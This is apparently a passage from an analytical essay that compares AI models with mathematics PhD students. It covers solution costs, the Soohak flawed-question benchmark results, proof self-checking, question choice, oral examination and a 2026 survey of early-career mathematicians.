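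The models were different too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal model. A mathematician working closely with Claude produced the Riemann hypothesis proof, three months after the date on which Bloom's problems were still open. Writing 17 million lines of Lean would probably have cost more than $300 by itself, so a success of that kind would not have counted under the FrontierMath Erdős rules.

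Cost figures for announced results can also leave out the money spent on problems the model failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that finding its ten August solutions took tokens worth about $2,000, or $200 each. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions on FrontierMath Erdős cost a similar $218 and $247, but the full benchmark run, including failed attempts, cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

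A PhD student's results are also selected. The thesis contains the problems that worked out, the adviser often chose them because they looked manageable, and nobody publishes a list of the ones the student abandoned. It would be unfair to compare a student's best work over five years with a model's average success rate on famous problems, and just as unfair to compare the Riemann hypothesis with an average student's thesis and conclude that any Claude user can now get thesis-level results on request.

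### How hard an ordinary open problem is

Bloom deliberately chose hard problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead took a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unsolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and finally to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the same model.

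Jenne and colleagues stress that these aren't success rates, because no experts checked the answers and some of the "solutions" missed the point. One counterexample to a number theory conjecture was the trivial group, which has only one element and which the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed the check, about 60% were standard examples that a specialist would know to try. Several proofs were of conjectures that somebody had already settled in a later preprint.

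Still, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed answers to 82 of the 200, typically for about a dollar each, but it solved none of Bloom's 68 problems with a budget of up to $300 each. Even if most of the 82 answers were wrong or trivial, the contrast suggests that open problems vary enormously in difficulty. Experts have tried and failed for decades to solve some, while others are open mainly because nobody has spent even a few hours on them.

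A report that a model solved an open problem is therefore weak evidence of thesis-level work until someone who knows the area has looked at the solution. Rajagopal could tell that one of ChatGPT's improvements was routine and the other original because he had spent a summer on the same problem. Few of the hundreds of results that models now produce have been read by someone who knows the problem that well.

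## Accounting for what problem scores leave out

Mathematics departments expect PhD students to do more than solve problems set by others. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) lists ten learning goals for a graduate programme. Exams and benchmarks mostly test one of them, which is knowing a subject's definitions and theorems and solving its standard problems. Other goals include reading unfamiliar mathematics, finding the first serious gap in a proof, noticing that an approach has failed, and judging whether a research question is worth pursuing.

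A student or a model can be weak at several of these abilities and still pass an exam, so it's worth looking at them separately. Glickenstein points out that a written qualifying exam can reward rehearsed proofs without showing whether the student could spot a faulty one.

### Noticing that a question is flawed

Soohak, the Korean benchmark discussed earlier, also has 99 ill-posed questions. Son and colleagues took them from submissions they had rejected for containing a contradiction, leaving out an assumption or having no unique answer.

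For example, suppose a model is asked how many symmetries in a group of six undo themselves when repeated, not counting the one that changes nothing. The answer is one for the rotations of a regular hexagon (the half-turn) and three for the symmetries of an equilateral triangle (the reflections). The question doesn't specify the group, so the right response is to point this out. On Soohak, a model gets credit only for diagnosing the flaw, not for giving a number or refusing without a mathematical reason.

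Each model had three tries at every question:

| Model | Flaws caught, average | Flaws caught at least once in three tries | Challenge problems solved, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
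| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

GLM-5 had the best average, 49.49%. It often caught a flaw on one try and missed it on another, which is a problem for someone who asks only once. Being good at hard problems didn't help much, since GLM-5 had the best average despite solving less than a third as many Challenge problems as Gemini-3-Pro.

Son and colleagues don't report how often each model wrongly rejected a sound question. A model that called every question ill-posed would catch all 99 flaws but score zero on the Challenge problems. None of these models did that, but some of GLM-5's lead could come from a greater tendency to call questions ill-posed.

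Son and colleagues conclude that catching flaws doesn't improve steadily with larger models or more computing, as solving Challenge problems does. Their figures support this better for computing than for size:

- **Computing.** With more reasoning and a token budget five times as large, GPT-OSS-120B went from catching 60 of the 99 flaws at least once to catching 55. Its score on the Challenge problems rose from 18.5% to 29.7% by the same measure.
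- **Size.** In the standard Qwen3 family, the smallest model caught 11 flaws, two middle-sized ones caught five each, and the largest caught 28. That is an uneven gain, but probably a real one. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from a later series, caught only five.

There are no human scores for comparison, because the five teams tried none of the 99 questions. The only hint of how people would do is that mathematicians and students had submitted these questions as sound, so they had presumably missed the flaws. An average PhD student might also miss many of them, so it would be wrong to read 49% as below student level.

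The results are also weak evidence about o3, which wasn't tested, and about the models of late 2026. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found errors that human reviewers had missed, so newer models can evidently help find flawed problems when asked. Noticing a flaw without being warned is harder. The model described earlier submitted the trivial group as a counterexample, whereas a good student would have asked whether it was meant to count.

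### Knowing when one's own proof is wrong

Some later systems are more cautious than the o3-class models that presented wrong proofs as correct on the USAMO. Siege left half of First Proof's October problems blank, although two of the five answers it submitted were still wrong. A model may also leave an answer blank because it ran out of tokens, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did on the Leipzig questions when it had no code interpreter, so a blank isn't always evidence that a model can detect its own failures.

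Glickenstein suggests giving 20% to 30% of a qualifying exam to tasks that test judgement, such as finding the error in a short argument. In one of his examples, a sequence of functions approaches a limit at every point, and their integrals approach the integral of the limit. A student claims that the functions must therefore approach the limit uniformly, meaning that they get close to it everywhere at once. The functions xⁿ between 0 and 1 are a counterexample. As n grows, they shrink towards 0 at every point below 1, and so does the area under them, 1/(n + 1), but each curve still rises to 1 at the right-hand end.

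The closest measurement in models is the grading study in which GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of flawed proofs as correct. But those proofs came from other models, and no students graded them. A more direct test would ask students and models how confident they are in each of their own proofs. If someone is 80% confident in each of fifty proofs, and that confidence is accurate, about forty should be correct.

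### Choosing questions

People chose the problems in every test described so far, including the roughly 4,000 behind OpenAI's October release, which OpenAI posed to its model. These results therefore can't show whether a model would pick a good question by itself.

Many mathematicians think people still matter most in choosing what to research. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, compares AI tools to high-speed rail, which carries a mathematician a long way but doesn't choose the destination. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026) recalls mathematicians saying, only weeks earlier, that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. These are opinions and could go out of date quickly. Specialists could test them by rating research questions without knowing whether a student or a model had proposed them.

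An average student might not do well on such a test. Advisers often choose a student's first problem, and a second-year student who has just passed qualifying exams may never have proposed one. A model that can't choose good questions is worse than a strong student near the end of a PhD, but not necessarily worse than the average student.

### Explaining work aloud, and what a paper proves

Caltech's qualifying exams are oral, whereas the exam results for models come from written answers. In an oral exam, Glickenstein would ask where a proof uses a hypothesis, which example shows the hypothesis is necessary, and what the student would try if the approach failed. A professor could type the same questions to a model, and Tao's conversation with o1 was a little like this. But none of the benchmarks covered here compares models and students on the same follow-up questions.

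Oral work may soon count for more in judging people as well. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that hiring and graduate education rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, and that papers alone not be decisive.

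*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) explains that a strong thesis used to be good evidence that its author had technical skill, persistence and some judgement. It is weaker evidence now, even for a student who never uses AI, because readers usually can't tell from the finished document how the student produced it.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are strong, and 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones have written a good paper. An applicant with a good paper is 80% likely to be strong. If AI raises those shares to 90% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones, an applicant with a good paper is only 60% likely to be strong.

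Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees a consensus forming among journal editors that they should judge the mathematics, not how much of it AI contributed. If so, hiring committees will need another way to judge what a candidate can do. The same problem arises well before the PhD. According to Higher Ed Dive, an MIT committee found that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum.

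These concerns don't justify dismissing proofs by models. Etingof and Gerovitch worry that the person named on a paper may lack the abilities it suggests. The First Proof organisers ran each system themselves, so they knew where the proofs came from. But if a good paper no longer shows that a person can choose problems or explain an argument under questioning, it certainly doesn't show that a model can.

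### What early-career mathematicians report

Graduate students have had little say in these comparisons. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 people between 17 September and 8 October 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). About 85% were graduate students and 15% postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

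DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than half of the survey respondents who use AI for research don't enjoy doing so, and that over three quarters of respondents feel less motivated to do research because of AI. Of the 181 people who said how they pay for a subscription, 62% pay at least part of it themselves. And 69.9% of respondents said they had become less likely in the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics.

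The written answers give a better idea of how people use the models, which includes searching the literature, understanding papers, writing code, catching errors in drafts and proving technical lemmas. One person said a lemma that used to take a few days might now take an hour. Another thought AI was probably at least as helpful as their adviser, though this compares AI with a professor rather than a graduate student. But someone else got a faulty proof of a small lemma and called the attempt "a complete and utter waste of time and money".

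Several people worried that they were learning less. One had begun asking AI to explain papers step by step, and found it harder each time to work through one alone. Another had missed some obvious observations because they weren't among the AI's suggestions. In May, Etingof (2026) had advised beginners to follow the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI. This is good advice, but it takes time, and some respondents felt they had to use AI heavily just to keep up with their peers.

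The percentages need caution, and Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey is not rigorous data collection. They asked colleagues to forward it to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it but didn't reply. If early-career mathematicians who had become less likely to stay were 2.3 times as likely to reply as the others, the survey would have produced a figure of about 70% even if only half of all early-career mathematicians were in that group. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, which may have changed some minds.

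Published papers provide a partial check on how widely mathematicians use AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found that disclosed use in recent preprints was rising sharply, but mainly in a few fields, led by combinatorics and number theory, and among relatively few authors. This doesn't contradict the survey. Papers leave out undisclosed use, and one respondent doubted that people were disclosing their use truthfully. A survey about AI may also attract people who use it heavily or strongly object to it.

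The survey isn't evidence about whether models match students. As one respondent complained, it didn't ask how competent AI is at mathematics.

### Whether a model can be compared with a learner

One could reasonably object that most of this is irrelevant, because the claim is about how well models do mathematics, not how a student develops over five years. Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who understands but doesn't share the view that "a theorem is a theorem no matter who proved it". *Math after AI* (2026) adds the practical argument that nobody who cares about the applications of mathematics can reasonably ignore discoveries made with AI. For example, an engineer who needs a theorem has no reason to care whether its prover will be any better next year.

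The reply is that a graduate student is in training, and a department values a student's early work partly for what it leads to. One survey respondent's first paper began when an older student needed some simple but tedious calculations. AI could have done them easily, but by doing them the respondent got a research project, learned a lot, and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. If a model had done them, the older student would have had the results, but the respondent would have missed those benefits.

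The two sides mean different things by "graduate level". The objection fits claims (a), (b) and (c), which are about solving graduate problems, scoring as well as students, and producing results fit for a thesis. The reply is closest to claim (d), usefulness to a professor, but judged over several years instead of one afternoon. A professor who takes on a student expects to give less help each year and to end up with a colleague.

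I would choose between them based on how the claim is worded. A claim that a model "can replace a graduate student" clearly involves growth, while a claim that it "solves exam problems as well as the average student" does not.

The objection also applies to only some of the abilities in this section. Growth may be irrelevant to the quality of a proof, but catching a flawed question or a mistake is part of doing mathematics well. A model that confidently answers a meaningless question has made a mathematical error, even if no one is comparing it with a student.

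Students can be worth training even if models outperform them, so it would be equally wrong to conclude from the value of training them that models must be worse. *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026) makes a case for training students that doesn't depend on their outperforming models. The two mathematicians assume for the sake of argument that AI alone can solve anything that people and AI can solve together, and that it is also better at explaining mathematics and choosing what to study next. Kontorovich still expects demand for trained mathematicians, because most people prefer to learn from other people and because mathematics teaches clear thinking. Koberda is less sure that this demand would survive without protection.

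### Memory, new versions and teams of agents

Tao's remark that students grow in a way an individual model does not was a fair description of o1. One survey respondent similarly wrote in 2026 that a language model immediately forgets whatever it came to understand while working on a problem. Newer systems could weaken this argument in three ways.

A model that saves notes can avoid repeating an approach that already failed. This helps on a long project, but it isn't the same as getting better at mathematics. To test for that improvement, researchers could let a model keep notes while it works on fifty problems in one field, then compare it with a copy without the notes on ten new problems. Students could take the same test to provide a human baseline for learning.

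The nearest evidence comes from outside mathematics. Guo cites scores of about 90% to 93% for leading systems on ARC-AGI-2, a set of fixed puzzles on which people average about 66%. On the interactive ARC-AGI-3, similar systems scored about 8 to 30, on a scale where the human baseline is 100. This suggests models were still much worse than people at working out an unfamiliar task as they went along. But Guo wrote in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Doing well at a short interactive task is also very different from learning a field over five years.

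**New versions.** OpenAI's models improved far more between o1 and GPT-6 Astra than most students do in two years. The series as a whole has grown, but OpenAI produced that growth by training new models. A professor who had spent months explaining a research area to o3 would have had to start again with its successor, apart from any notes that could be carried over.

**Teams of agents.** Several copies of a model can try different approaches and check each other's proofs. This may be why ProofCouncil beat GPT-6 Astra alone in First Proof's October round. Teams are a weaker answer to the point about growth, because a team that starts each problem from scratch learns no more from the previous one than a single model would.
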